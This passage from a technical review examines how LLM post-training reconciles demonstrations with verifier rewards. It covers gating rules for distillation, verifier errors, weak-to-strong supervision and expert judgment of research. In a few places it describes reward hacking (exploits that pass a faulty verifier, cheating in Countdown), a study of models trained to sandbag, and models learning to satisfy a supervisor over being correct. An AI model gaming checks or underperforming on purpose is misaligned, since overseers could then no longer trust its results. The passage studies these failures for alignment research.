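In the same tests, the SFT model scored 44.1, the RLVR model 45.5, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning 48.2. Joint training with a plain SFT loss scored only 40.1. However, DoTS used the SFT model that Yan and colleagues released, which was produced with the faulty software. Limozin and colleagues' corrected SFT averaged 52.2 on the same six benchmarks without reinforcement learning, so the merged model would probably not beat a corrected pipeline.

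Merging also gives no reason to prefer the right answer when demonstrations and rewards conflict. A model that always writes 12/36 is as consistent as one that always writes 1/3 or always writes 1/2.

### Reducing imitation over time

Several groups recommend reducing the weight on imitation as training proceeds. CHORD-μ does this by lowering the weight, μ, on a schedule. When Zhang and colleagues fixed μ instead, values of 0.5 and 0.1 lowered the reward, and 0.02 gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. They argue that a fixed weight keeps pulling the model between two ways of reasoning, while a falling weight lets it learn first from the demonstrator and then from its own attempts. CHORD-μ beat their best run of SFT followed by reinforcement learning by 1.0 to 2.4 points on three competition benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose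 SFT baselines may need an audit, though they did not rerun it.

Yan, Schwing and Wang give a different reason, which is that a model soon overfits when it is trained on the same 128 demonstrations at every step. Their method, FEST, treats each demonstration as better than the model's own attempt at the same problem. It raises the demonstration's probability and lowers the attempt's, and it does so less strongly as the demonstration becomes relatively more likely. This applies even when the attempt passes the verifier's check, though a separate setting controls the strength in that case. FEST thus gives the demonstrations priority over the verifier on those 128 problems and trains on the rest with ordinary rewards.

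| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.8 |
| With SFT on the full dataset at a fixed weight | 37.3 |
| With SFT on 128 demonstrations at a falling weight | 39.9 |
| FEST, in its GRPO version | 42.4 |

The second and third rows differ in the number of demonstrations as well as the schedule, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a falling weight. FEST's further gain came from pushing the model away from its own attempts.

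In HPT, imitation decreases without a schedule because the model fails fewer problems as it improves. Yan, Schwing and Wang found that SFT made up only 2% of the data by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues point out that SFT followed by reinforcement learning can be seen as the most abrupt schedule, with μ dropping from 1 to 0. The success of this approach in Limozin and colleagues' experiments is consistent with using demonstrations early, but not with the claim that the change has to be gradual.

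Ending training with little imitation also favours the verifier when demonstrations and rewards conflict. If both signals applied to the marble problem, the weighted-objective formula would give 12/36 a probability of about 5% at CHORD-μ's final weight, assuming plain expected reward. Under CHORD-φ, the reward would push against 12/36 at least nine times as strongly as the demonstration pushed towards it, whatever its probability, so 12/36 would eventually disappear.

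## Experiments with rules that pick a winner case by case

A fixed weight or a schedule settles every conflict at a given point in training the same way, regardless of which signal is right. A gate can settle conflicts individually by admitting or blocking one signal for a particular prompt, response or token. Most of the recent gates are for on-policy distillation, where a teacher's token probabilities replace a finished demonstration.

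### Older rules from robotics and games

In 2018 Ashvin Nair and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on demonstrations and rewards together, with a gate called the Q-filter. It relies on a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The policy π imitates a demonstrated action a* only if the critic rates it above the policy's own choice:

Q(s, a*) > Q(s, π(s)).

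*Reinforcement Learning with Supervision from Noisy Demonstrations* (Ning and Huang, 2020) uses a similar rule. The policy imitates a demonstrated step only if the demonstration's total reward from that state onward is at least what the current policy would be expected to earn from there. An untrained policy earns little, so it imitates nearly every step at first and drops the weaker ones as it improves. If a language model's only reward were the final verdict, the model would always imitate an accepted demonstration under this rule. It would imitate a rejected one only while its estimated pass rate was zero, much like HPT's switch.

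In 2021, Luca Weihs and colleagues proposed adaptive insubordination, a gate that does not depend on the reward. It is meant for cases where the teacher can see something the student can't, such as a full map of a maze. They train an auxiliary policy by imitation alone. Where even that policy fails to match the teacher, the student relies less on imitation and more on reward.

In a game or a simulator, the reward usually defines the task, so it is a safe standard for judging a demonstration. A verifier for mathematics only approximates the task, but most of the newer gates still judge demonstrations by its output.

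### Dropping an opposed update

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, trained models to classify texts, such as film reviews by sentiment. The model first guesses a label, then reasons about the guess, then gives a final answer. SFT trains the guess on the correct label, and GRPO rewards the final answer and the format. The two losses cover different tokens but change the same parameters, so their gradients can still point in opposing directions. The rule for each update is

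g = g_SFT + g_RL if g_SFT · g_RL > 0, and g = g_RL otherwise.

GTA was more accurate than SFT on all four datasets with all three models, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Its lead over GRPO was larger. On tweets labelled by emotion, for example, Qwen2.5-3B scored 92.5% with GTA, 91.4% with SFT and 82.5% with GRPO.

The experiments don't show how much the gradient rule contributed, because Zeng and colleagues did not test the method without it. Two unrelated gradients have a negative dot product about half the time, so the rule may discard many harmless SFT updates. The label and the reward also came from the same answer key, so the correct answer was always the same for both.

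### Whether a teacher's confidence reveals its mistakes

Plain on-policy distillation applies the teacher's signal to every prompt, including those the teacher can't solve. If the teacher were less confident on those prompts, a gate could use the teacher's confidence instead of a verifier.

To test this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, sampled ten teacher responses to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, and checked them with a verifier. They called a prompt reliable if at least 70% of its responses passed. When they compared a randomly chosen reliable prompt with a randomly chosen unreliable one, teacher confidence was higher on the reliable prompt 73% of the time in mathematics but only 51% of the time in code, barely better than guessing.

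On prompts where fewer than half of the responses passed the verifier, the teacher's most confident response was wrong 84% of the time on code and 61% of the time on mathematics. A randomly chosen response to these prompts would also fail more than half the time, so the 61% is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence than it appears. Responses counted as wrong if the verifier rejected them, including any that were actually correct.

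Disagreement between teacher and student is also a poor guide to correctness in mathematics. In *DiffGate*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) tested whether a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average disagreement with an 8-billion-parameter teacher was higher on the student's wrong responses than on its right ones. It was higher in 50% and 49% of comparisons on mathematics, which is chance, and in 60% on code. Within a wrong response, large disagreements sometimes fell on ordinary words instead of the decisive mistake.

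### Distilling only when teacher and verifier agree

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, use the verifier to decide which of the student's responses to distil on. Their method, RG-OPD, compares L_T and L_S, the log-probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the whole response. It keeps a response with advantage A if

(A > 0 and L_T > L_S) or (A ≤ 0 and L_T < L_S).

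Suppose the student answers the marble problem with 1/3 and the verifier accepts it. If the teacher assigns the response a higher probability than the student does, distillation proceeds. If the teacher assigns it a lower probability, distillation would tend to make a correct response less likely, so the gate blocks it. A blocked response has no effect on the student, because the verifier only controls the gate and adds no reward.

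With a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, RG-OPD averaged 46.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for plain distillation and 42.7 for the untrained student. RG-OPD only partly prevented distillation from lowering the student's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The score fell from 52.1 to 48.6 with RG-OPD and to 46.3 with plain distillation.

When every response in a group passes, all the GRPO advantages are zero, so the formula makes the gate treat the responses as if they had failed. It blocks distillation on the ones the teacher favours and distils on the ones the teacher disfavours, which is the kind of update Akhondzadeh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

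### Grading the teacher before using it

Zhang, Sun and colleagues choose between the teacher and the verifier once per prompt. In teacher-gated on-policy distillation (TGOPD), the teacher writes three solutions and the verifier grades them. If at least two pass, the student learns only from the teacher's token probabilities. Otherwise it learns only from the verifier's rewards, using GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

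They also reran RG-OPD under the same conditions. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and instruction following, with a separate student for each field.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| RG-OPD | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| TGOPD | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| GRPO only (the teachers) | 57.6 | 64.9 |

RG-OPD outperformed plain distillation with the smaller model but not with the larger one. The teachers were the same base models trained with GRPO alone, and on average they scored higher than every distilled student. This comparison does not equalise the amount of training, and distillation's main advantage is that it needs fewer steps.

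Part of TGOPD's gain comes from leaving out the teacher on prompts where it fails. In mathematics, the 4B student averaged 62.2 with plain distillation, 63.5 when the researchers removed the teacher on those prompts without replacing it, and 64.7 when they replaced it with GRPO. When one 4B student learned all three fields at once, removing the teacher without a replacement did slightly better than replacing it with GRPO, with 55.0 against 54.5.

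With five teacher attempts per prompt, results on the three mathematics benchmarks peaked when the gate required three passes. Requiring all five lowered the score on HMMT to 52.0, below the 54.3 for plain distillation. The extra attempts added little training time, because the teacher's hardware is otherwise idle while the student generates its responses. In a matched run with the 35B model, they lengthened each training step by 5.9%.

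### Adjusting the strength of the teacher's signal

Some rules always keep part of the teacher's signal and use the verifier to adjust it. *SG-OPD* (2026) multiplies the verifier's advantage by the teacher's advantage for each token. If the product is positive, the two agree, and the method pushes the student past the teacher, in the direction from the student's starting model to the teacher. If they disagree, it multiplies the teacher's signal by a factor β between 0 and 1.

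The best setting for β was 1, which leaves the teacher's signal unchanged. In the most successful version, the teacher's signal therefore prevails in every conflict over a token, and the verifier only determines where to amplify it. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 29.5% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 27.6% for plain distillation. Amplifying every token equally lowered the average to 24.7%, while the token rule alone raised it to 28.8%. The rest of the gain came from teacher-written solutions early in training, and performance fell back to the level of plain distillation when the verifier did not filter them for correct answers.

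Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, adjust the strength for each prompt. They calculate the correlation c, within a group of responses, between the verifier's reward and the teacher's preference for each response relative to a reference model, which is the untrained student. The student then learns to match a distribution proportional to

π_teacher^(1 + λc) · π_ref^(−λc), with λ = 0.25.

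Suppose the teacher gives 12/36 a probability of 90%, the reference gives it 50%, and both give the remaining probability to 1/3. If we treat each answer as a single token, the target for 12/36 is 94% when the verifier fully agrees with the teacher's ranking and 84% when it fully disagrees. The verifier can therefore weaken the teacher's influence but not reverse it.

With a 4-billion-parameter student, the method averaged 66.4 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.7 for plain distillation. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the averages were 53.3 and 50.9. Adding a GRPO loss to distillation gained no more than 0.1 points with either student. A fixed amplification that ignores the verifier reached 65.3 and 52.3, so it accounts for a good part of the method's gain. When four responses were sampled per prompt, all four passed or all four failed on about 65% of prompts. The correlation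 is undefined for those prompts, so Shi and colleagues use the fixed amplification instead.

DiffGate adds a teacher term to GRPO, but only for rejected responses. If p is the share of a group that passes, the signal for a token in a rejected response is

A_GRPO + λ(1 − p)^γ · 2 tanh(Δ/2),

where Δ is the log of the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. The tanh function keeps the last factor between −2 and 2, so a single extreme disagreement cannot dominate. The teacher's weight is greatest when every response fails, where GRPO alone would teach nothing.

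Compared with GRPO, DiffGate raised average accuracy on code by 1.7 points in a student with 0.6 billion parameters and by 1.8 points in one with 1.7 billion. On mathematics, it lowered average accuracy by 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. DiffGate helped more when the students had several attempts. The share of code problems that the larger student solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 55.7% to 61.4%. Making the teacher's weight independent of p lowered average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

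### Combining three signals as probabilities

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Conflicting Signals in LLM Post-Training*, combine three signals for each token:

- R_V is the verdict, +1 for an accepted response and −1 for a rejected one.
- R_O is the token's advantage in ordinary on-policy distillation, the same quantity as DiffGate's Δ.
- R_D is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the probability the same teacher gave before its own reinforcement learning.

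In their experiments, the three signals did not all point the same way for 79.9% of the tokens where all three were nonzero. Three independent coin flips would also fail to agree 75% of the time, so the figure is mainly evidence that the signals carry different information, rather than that they conflict heavily. In the most common conflict, only R_O pointed the opposite way from the other two, and 90.6% of those cases occurred in accepted responses.

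Their method, MOPA, uses each signal as evidence about whether the token helps or hurts. It assumes that the signals' errors are independent and that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Each signal then multiplies or divides the odds that the token helps by 1 + w|R|/τ. The default settings are τ = 1/4 and weights w of 1 for the verdict, 1/8 for R_O and 1/32 for R_D, so the three factors are

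5, 1 + |R_O|/2, and 1 + |R_D|/8.

The token's update is (o − 1)/(o + 1), where o is the final odds, so it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier accepts a response, but both teacher signals for a token are −2. The odds are then 5/(2 × 1.25) = 2, and the update is +1/3. The token still becomes more likely, but the update is half what it would be with the verdict alone.

| Verdict | R_O | R_D | Odds that the token helps | Update |
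|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0 | 0 | 5 | +0.67 |
| Accepted | +2 | +2 | 12.5 | +0.85 |
| Accepted | −2 | −2 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Accepted | −8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepted | −8 | −8 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Rejected | +2 | +2 | 0.5 | −0.33 |

R_O can overturn an acceptance by itself only if it is below −8, where the teacher assigns the token a probability about 3,000 times lower than the student does. R_D alone would have to be below −32. If both have the same size, they overturn the verdict when each reaches a size of about 4.4.

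In practice this did not happen. In the best run, every update went in the verifier's direction, and the teacher signals affected only its size. They were still essential, because training on the verdict alone collapsed. Removing R_O lowered the average score by 52 points on a scale where the teacher scores 100, while removing either the verdict or R_D lowered it by less than three points. With all three signals, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 59.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for plain distillation.

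### When the verifier is wrong

Most of these methods rely on the verifier to identify the teacher's mistakes, and some define correctness by its verdicts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define a teacher's reliability as the probability that the verifier accepts its response. Yu and colleagues define the true value of a token as its effect on the expected verdict. Under these definitions, a teacher who gives a right answer that the verifier can't parse counts as unreliable. But when demonstrators are good and false negatives are common, a rejected answer may well be right.

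None of the main experiments behind these rules planted errors in the verifier. Their test scores don't show how the rules handle such errors, because mathematics benchmarks usually rely on automated answer checks too. If the test checker makes the same mistake as the training checker, a model that learns to satisfy the training checker will score well. A direct test would follow Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments by planting a fault in the training verifier and then evaluating the trained model with an exact check.

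The formulas predict what each rule would do after a false negative. Suppose the student's response and the teacher's own solutions all end in 12/36, the verifier accepts only "1/3", and the teacher assigns the student's response a higher probability than the student does.

| Rule | Every response is rejected | One response, with 1/3, is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RG-OPD | No change | No change from the rejected responses |
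| TGOPD | No change | Toward 1/3 |
| SG-OPD, β = 1 | Toward 12/36 | Toward 12/36 |
| Verifiable On-Policy Distillation | Toward 12/36, amplified | Toward 12/36, more weakly |
| DiffGate | Toward 12/36 | Depends on the teacher's preference |
| MOPA | Away from 12/36 | Away from 12/36 |

The rules give very different results from the same verdict. Under RG-OPD, the student misses a chance to learn but isn't pushed away from a right answer that the teacher supports. SG-OPD and Verifiable On-Policy Distillation mostly preserve the teacher's answer. MOPA makes 12/36 less likely unless the teacher signals are very strong. GTA would also follow the verifier.

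DiffGate's result depends on how many responses the verifier accepts. With λ = 0.5, γ = 1 and groups of 16, a single accepted response gives each rejected one an advantage of −0.25. The teacher's term outweighs this on any token that the teacher considers at least 1.7 times as probable as the student does. Once six of the 16 responses are accepted, the advantage is −0.75 and the teacher's term can't exceed 0.63, so the verifier's penalty is larger on every token. The teacher can therefore offset the penalty on a wrongly rejected answer early in training, but not after the model has learned to produce the accepted form.

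TGOPD's three teacher attempts protect against random verifier errors but not systematic ones. If the teacher is always right and the verifier randomly rejects 10% of right responses, at least two of the three attempts pass 97% of the time. If it rejects 45%, that falls to 57%. A checker that can't read 12/36 rejects every answer in that form, however many attempts the teacher makes. The gate then removes the teacher on exactly the prompts where the verifier's reward is wrong.

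MOPA could account for an unreliable verifier, because its formula already weights the verdict. For the earlier verifier, with a 1% false-positive rate and a 45% false-negative rate, a rejection should get a factor of 2.2 instead of 5, and R_O would overturn it at 2.4 instead of 8. These numbers are rough, because a wrong response can contain good tokens. An acceptance should get a factor of 55, so the method would need separate weights for acceptances and rejections. Yu and colleagues chose a single weight based on benchmark results, and lowering it relative to the teacher's signal reduced the score.

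DiffGate and TGOPD are vulnerable to the verifier's false positives in different ways. DiffGate turns off the teacher's term on every accepted response, so the teacher cannot discourage an exploit that passes the check. TGOPD ignores the verifier's result for the student on prompts where the teacher usually succeeds, which makes exploits useless there. But it relies entirely on the verifier where the teacher fails, and the Countdown experiments suggest that these are the prompts where a reward is most likely to reinforce cheating.

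## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

The gates in the previous experiments use a verifier or a teacher to catch the other's mistakes, so at least one of them has to be reliable on the prompt. If a model is more capable than all its supervisors, their demonstrations may be worse than its own attempts, and the supervisors may reject good answers they don't understand.

### Imitating a weaker supervisor

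Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by having a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

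PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In an image classification experiment, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The supervisor gave demonstrations or verdicts, depending on the task. For chess puzzles, it supplied a move. For 22 language datasets, it gave a yes-or-no judgment, often about whether a proposed answer was correct. For the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, it judged which of two responses people would prefer.

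| Task | PGR with plain SFT | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to about 40% with closer ones | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences between responses | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses |

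The stronger student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but none of the added techniques worked on all three tasks. Results were weakest on the preference data task, which is the most similar to building a verifier for open-ended work.

### The confidence loss

Plain SFT trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes along with everything else. Burns and colleagues added a term that lets the student keep its own answer. Let f be the probability that the student gives to "correct", and f_w the supervisor's probability. Let f̂ be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

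(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE is cross-entropy, the log loss that SFT also uses. This is equivalent to imitating a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch fell above it. They raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, or to 0.5 for others, over the first fifth of training.

Suppose the task is to judge whether 1/2 is the right answer to the marble problem. The supervisor mistakenly divides 12 by 24, so it gives 1/2 a 70% probability of being correct. The student gives it 20%. If the threshold is 0.5, f̂ is 0.

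| α | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Moves up, toward accepting 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | Moves up, but still rejects 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 0.175 | Moves slightly down |

Once α reaches 0.5, even a completely confident supervisor cannot raise the target above 0.5. With a final α of 0.75, though, the target stays above 0.5 for about the first 8% of training. If the student starts to accept 1/2 during that period, f̂ becomes 1 and the final target rises to 0.925, so the added term reinforces the supervisor's mistake. The term would also reinforce a student's confident rejection of a correct label.

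With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss did slightly worse than plain SFT for smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable. The threshold rule also requires a small set of possible labels in known proportions, so the method can't be applied directly to written solutions.

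### Mistakes that a student can copy

The student's gain depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every mistake. The student barely outperformed the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they included the supervisor's answer in every prompt. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain SFT, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

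Larger students in the main experiments copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human text may predict human mistakes very well, and so may imitate them. They also warn that the pretraining data probably contained material similar to many of the tasks, which makes the right answers easier to draw out. The image experiment is some evidence against this second concern, since its students had never seen a classification label before. The study did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether a model could exploit the students trained as reward models.

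Later theory has tried to explain why students improve at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one account in which the student gains because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists others, including the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that ties the gain to disagreement:

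student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. Disagreement alone does not guarantee improvement, because a student that disagreed with the supervisor at random would have both a large misfit and a large ε. On a task with two labels, every disagreement either corrects a mistake or adds one. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that corrects 15 of every 100 labels and introduces 5 new errors reaches 80% accuracy.

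*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, as originally found, students can surpass weak supervisors but still trail models trained on correct labels. Yuan and colleagues' students likewise improved when trained on reasoning traces from smaller teachers, even incorrect traces. The finding is less certain when the data are biased. *Trust Functions* cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student when the test data differ from the training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most work in this area assumes clean data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where the student is most confident, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried that loss on its own without success.

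### Reinforcement learning on weak rewards

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) found that models trained to underperform regained their performance more reliably when they were trained on a weak supervisor's demonstrations and then with its rewards than when they were trained with either alone.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on mathematics, science and graph problems under weak supervision, which meant very few problems, wrong reference answers, or rewards that the model generated itself.

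A share of the correct reference answers was replaced with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong references, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to the result with correct references. At 50%, Llama did worse in mathematics and science, and Qwen did worse on graph problems. Qwen kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong references.

Zhu and Kang's measurements are compatible with those of Rahman and colleagues, although Zhu and Kang called a similar kind of error destructive. They found an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, which would be hard to see in a training curve. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could already solve every problem some of the time.

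Qwen's tolerance of 70% is more surprising, because at that level J, measured between the right answer and the stored wrong one, averages −0.4, which should make the model worse. One possible explanation is that correct solutions share methods across problems while mistakes vary more. Another is that Qwen models can improve on math benchmarks even when rewards carry no information about correctness, as the *Spurious Rewards* experiments found.

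Rahman and colleagues relate these differences to how quickly the training reward stops rising. They define saturation as the first step where the average reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows runs with only eight training problems. The gains are measured on MATH-500 for mathematics and on a held-out set of hard problems for science.

| Model | Saturation, mathematics | Gain by then | Saturation, science | Gain by then |
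|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Step 302 | 29.7 points | Step 268 | 14.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step 170 | 32.1 points | Step 161 | 6.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 55 | 10.8 points | Step 61 | 1.8 points |

Llama reached a high reward quickly by memorising the answers. In mathematics, its training reward rose almost as fast when most of the reference answers were wrong as when they were correct. According to a judging model, the reasoning in Llama's correct mathematics responses often didn't support the answer. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the failure.

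The link is less consistent in the other subjects. On graph problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama saturated at step 29 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen at step 150, yet Llama gained slightly more on one of the two test tasks. In science, nearly all responses from every model had reasoning that supported the answer. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures by counting variety only among well-supported responses. The combined measure identified the model that generalised best in all three subjects. Because they had so few models to rank, this evidence is weaker than that from their next experiment, in which they changed the model before reinforcement learning.

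Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Every trace had a correct final answer. Before fine-tuning, they further pretrained some versions on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. The table shows how much each version then gained from reinforcement learning.

| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote as reward | 70% wrong references |
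|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | None | None | None |
| SFT on final solutions | None | None | None |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Modest | Modest | None |
| Further pretraining, SFT on final solutions | Little or none | Little or none | Modest |
| Further pretraining, SFT on reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

SFT on traces delayed saturation and made the reasoning support the answers more often. When 70% of the references were wrong, it helped only after the extra pretraining. Rahman and colleagues attribute its benefit to the content of the traces, although the traces also contained about four times as many tokens as the final solutions. They consider both token counts negligible next to the 52 billion tokens of extra pretraining, but that comparison doesn't apply to the versions without it.

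In this experiment, only the demonstrations, not the rewards, had passed a reliable check. Good demonstrations therefore made poor rewards more useful, at least for one small model in mathematics.

### Rewards from the model itself

Without reference answers, a model can reward itself. Majority voting treats the most common answer in a group as correct, while a self-certainty reward favours responses the model wrote with high confidence. Rahman and colleagues tested both on 1,024 problems. Under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged on a single output that always won the vote. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

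A majority vote adds no outside information about which answer is right, so it usually reinforces the model's most common answer. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for majority answers that give an average J of 0.48 on MATH-500 and −0.46 on AIME 2024, if each right majority counts as a J of 1 and each wrong one as −1. Voting is therefore most promising on problems that the model already tends to solve.

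Outside checks can correct a wrong majority, but the number needed depends on how the developer uses them. Suppose a trusted check replaces the vote on a share q of the updates for one problem. In a large group with only two answers, updates based on the check and updates based on the wrong vote are equally strong and opposite in direction. The net update toward the right answer is therefore proportional to 2q − 1, which is positive only if the check covers more than half of the updates. Egashira and colleagues needed a similar share to stop their worst collapses.

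Storing the result of a check takes much less work. Once someone has confirmed that 1/3 is correct, that answer can replace the vote every time the problem comes up. A small set of stored answers can also reveal a collapse early, because accuracy on those problems will fall while the model's agreement with itself keeps rising. A few such answers may also steady training on the unchecked problems, depending on how much the problems have in common. Rahman and colleagues' SFT on checked traces made voting useful for a model that had failed with it, but this took tens of thousands of traces.

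### How reliably experts judge research

The quality of an outside check is limited by the people or software that make it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

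| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Researchers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If one proposal in each pair is truly better, and researchers make mistakes independently and equally often, 53% agreement means that each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. Discussion helped only when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards, and that result is based on 65 comparisons.

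Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would work, and in 21% they disagreed about importance, tractability and novelty.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

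TASTE measures agreement with a small group of researchers and doesn't test which proposals would succeed. Models can do useful research when a benchmark measures the outcome. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that AI agents significantly reduced ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure.

### Dividing trusted effort between demonstrating and checking

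Suppose a trusted person needs 60 minutes to write a demonstration and 5 minutes to check a response. Checking a group of eight responses takes 40 minutes, but GRPO learns from these checks only if some responses pass and others fail. If the model solves the problem with probability s, the probability of such a mixed group is 1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸.

| Model's success rate | Groups with mixed verdicts | Minutes of checking per mixed group |
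|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 518 |
| 5% | 34% | 119 |
| 13% | 67% | 60 |
| 50% | 99% | 40 |

If a mixed group teaches as much as a demonstration, people should demonstrate on problems that the model solves less than about 13% of the time and check its attempts on the others, except those it almost always solves. The 13% figure depends on the assumed times. Rahman and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Llama needed good demonstrations before it could use weak rewards, while Qwen models with strong mathematical pretraining did not.

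The results of Burns and colleagues help in choosing which verdicts to check. Random mistakes partly average out in training, so correcting them one by one helps little. Mistakes that the student can predict do more damage, and a person who finds the pattern behind them may be able to correct many labels at once. For example, if the supervisor's errors depend on how a response is worded, it makes sense to check similarly worded responses as a group.

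Checking takes longer when judgments are difficult. In the example, once a check takes more than 7.5 minutes, a demonstration takes less time at every success rate. The researchers in TASTE spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and afterwards only 18% of the comparisons came from strong-confidence judgments. But a demonstration of research would also take far longer than an hour. Baig and colleagues modelled their proposals on human-written ones for four-month projects. Judging proposals is still a much faster way to supervise than carrying them out, provided that people discuss the cases and discard the verdicts they remain unsure of.

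## What models learn about whose judgment counts

If a supervisor is sometimes wrong, a model in training can learn to give either correct answers or answers the supervisor will approve. Training scores rarely show which it has learned, because the approved answer is usually also correct. The difference matters later, when the model works on problems that nobody can check well.

### Three policies that look alike

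Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 prompts. On 980 of them, the demonstration is right and the verifier accepts only that answer. On 12, the demonstration is right but the verifier accepts only a wrong answer, perhaps because the stored reference answer is wrong. On the remaining 8, the demonstration is wrong and the verifier accepts only the right answer. The table compares a policy that always copies the demonstration, one that always gives the answer the verifier accepts, and one that always gives the right answer.

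| Policy | Matches the demonstration | Passes the verifier | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the demonstrator | 1,000 | 980 | 992 |
| Satisfies the verifier | 980 | 1,000 | 988 |
| Gives the right answer | 992 | 988 | 1,000 |

The policy that gives right answers doesn't get the highest score on either training signal. If a developer adds the two scores together, all three policies get 1,980, because a policy earns one point on each conflict whichever side it takes. If the demonstrator and the verifier also made the same mistake on 10 of the 980 prompts where they agree, the policy that gives right answers would lose 20 points and the other two would lose none.

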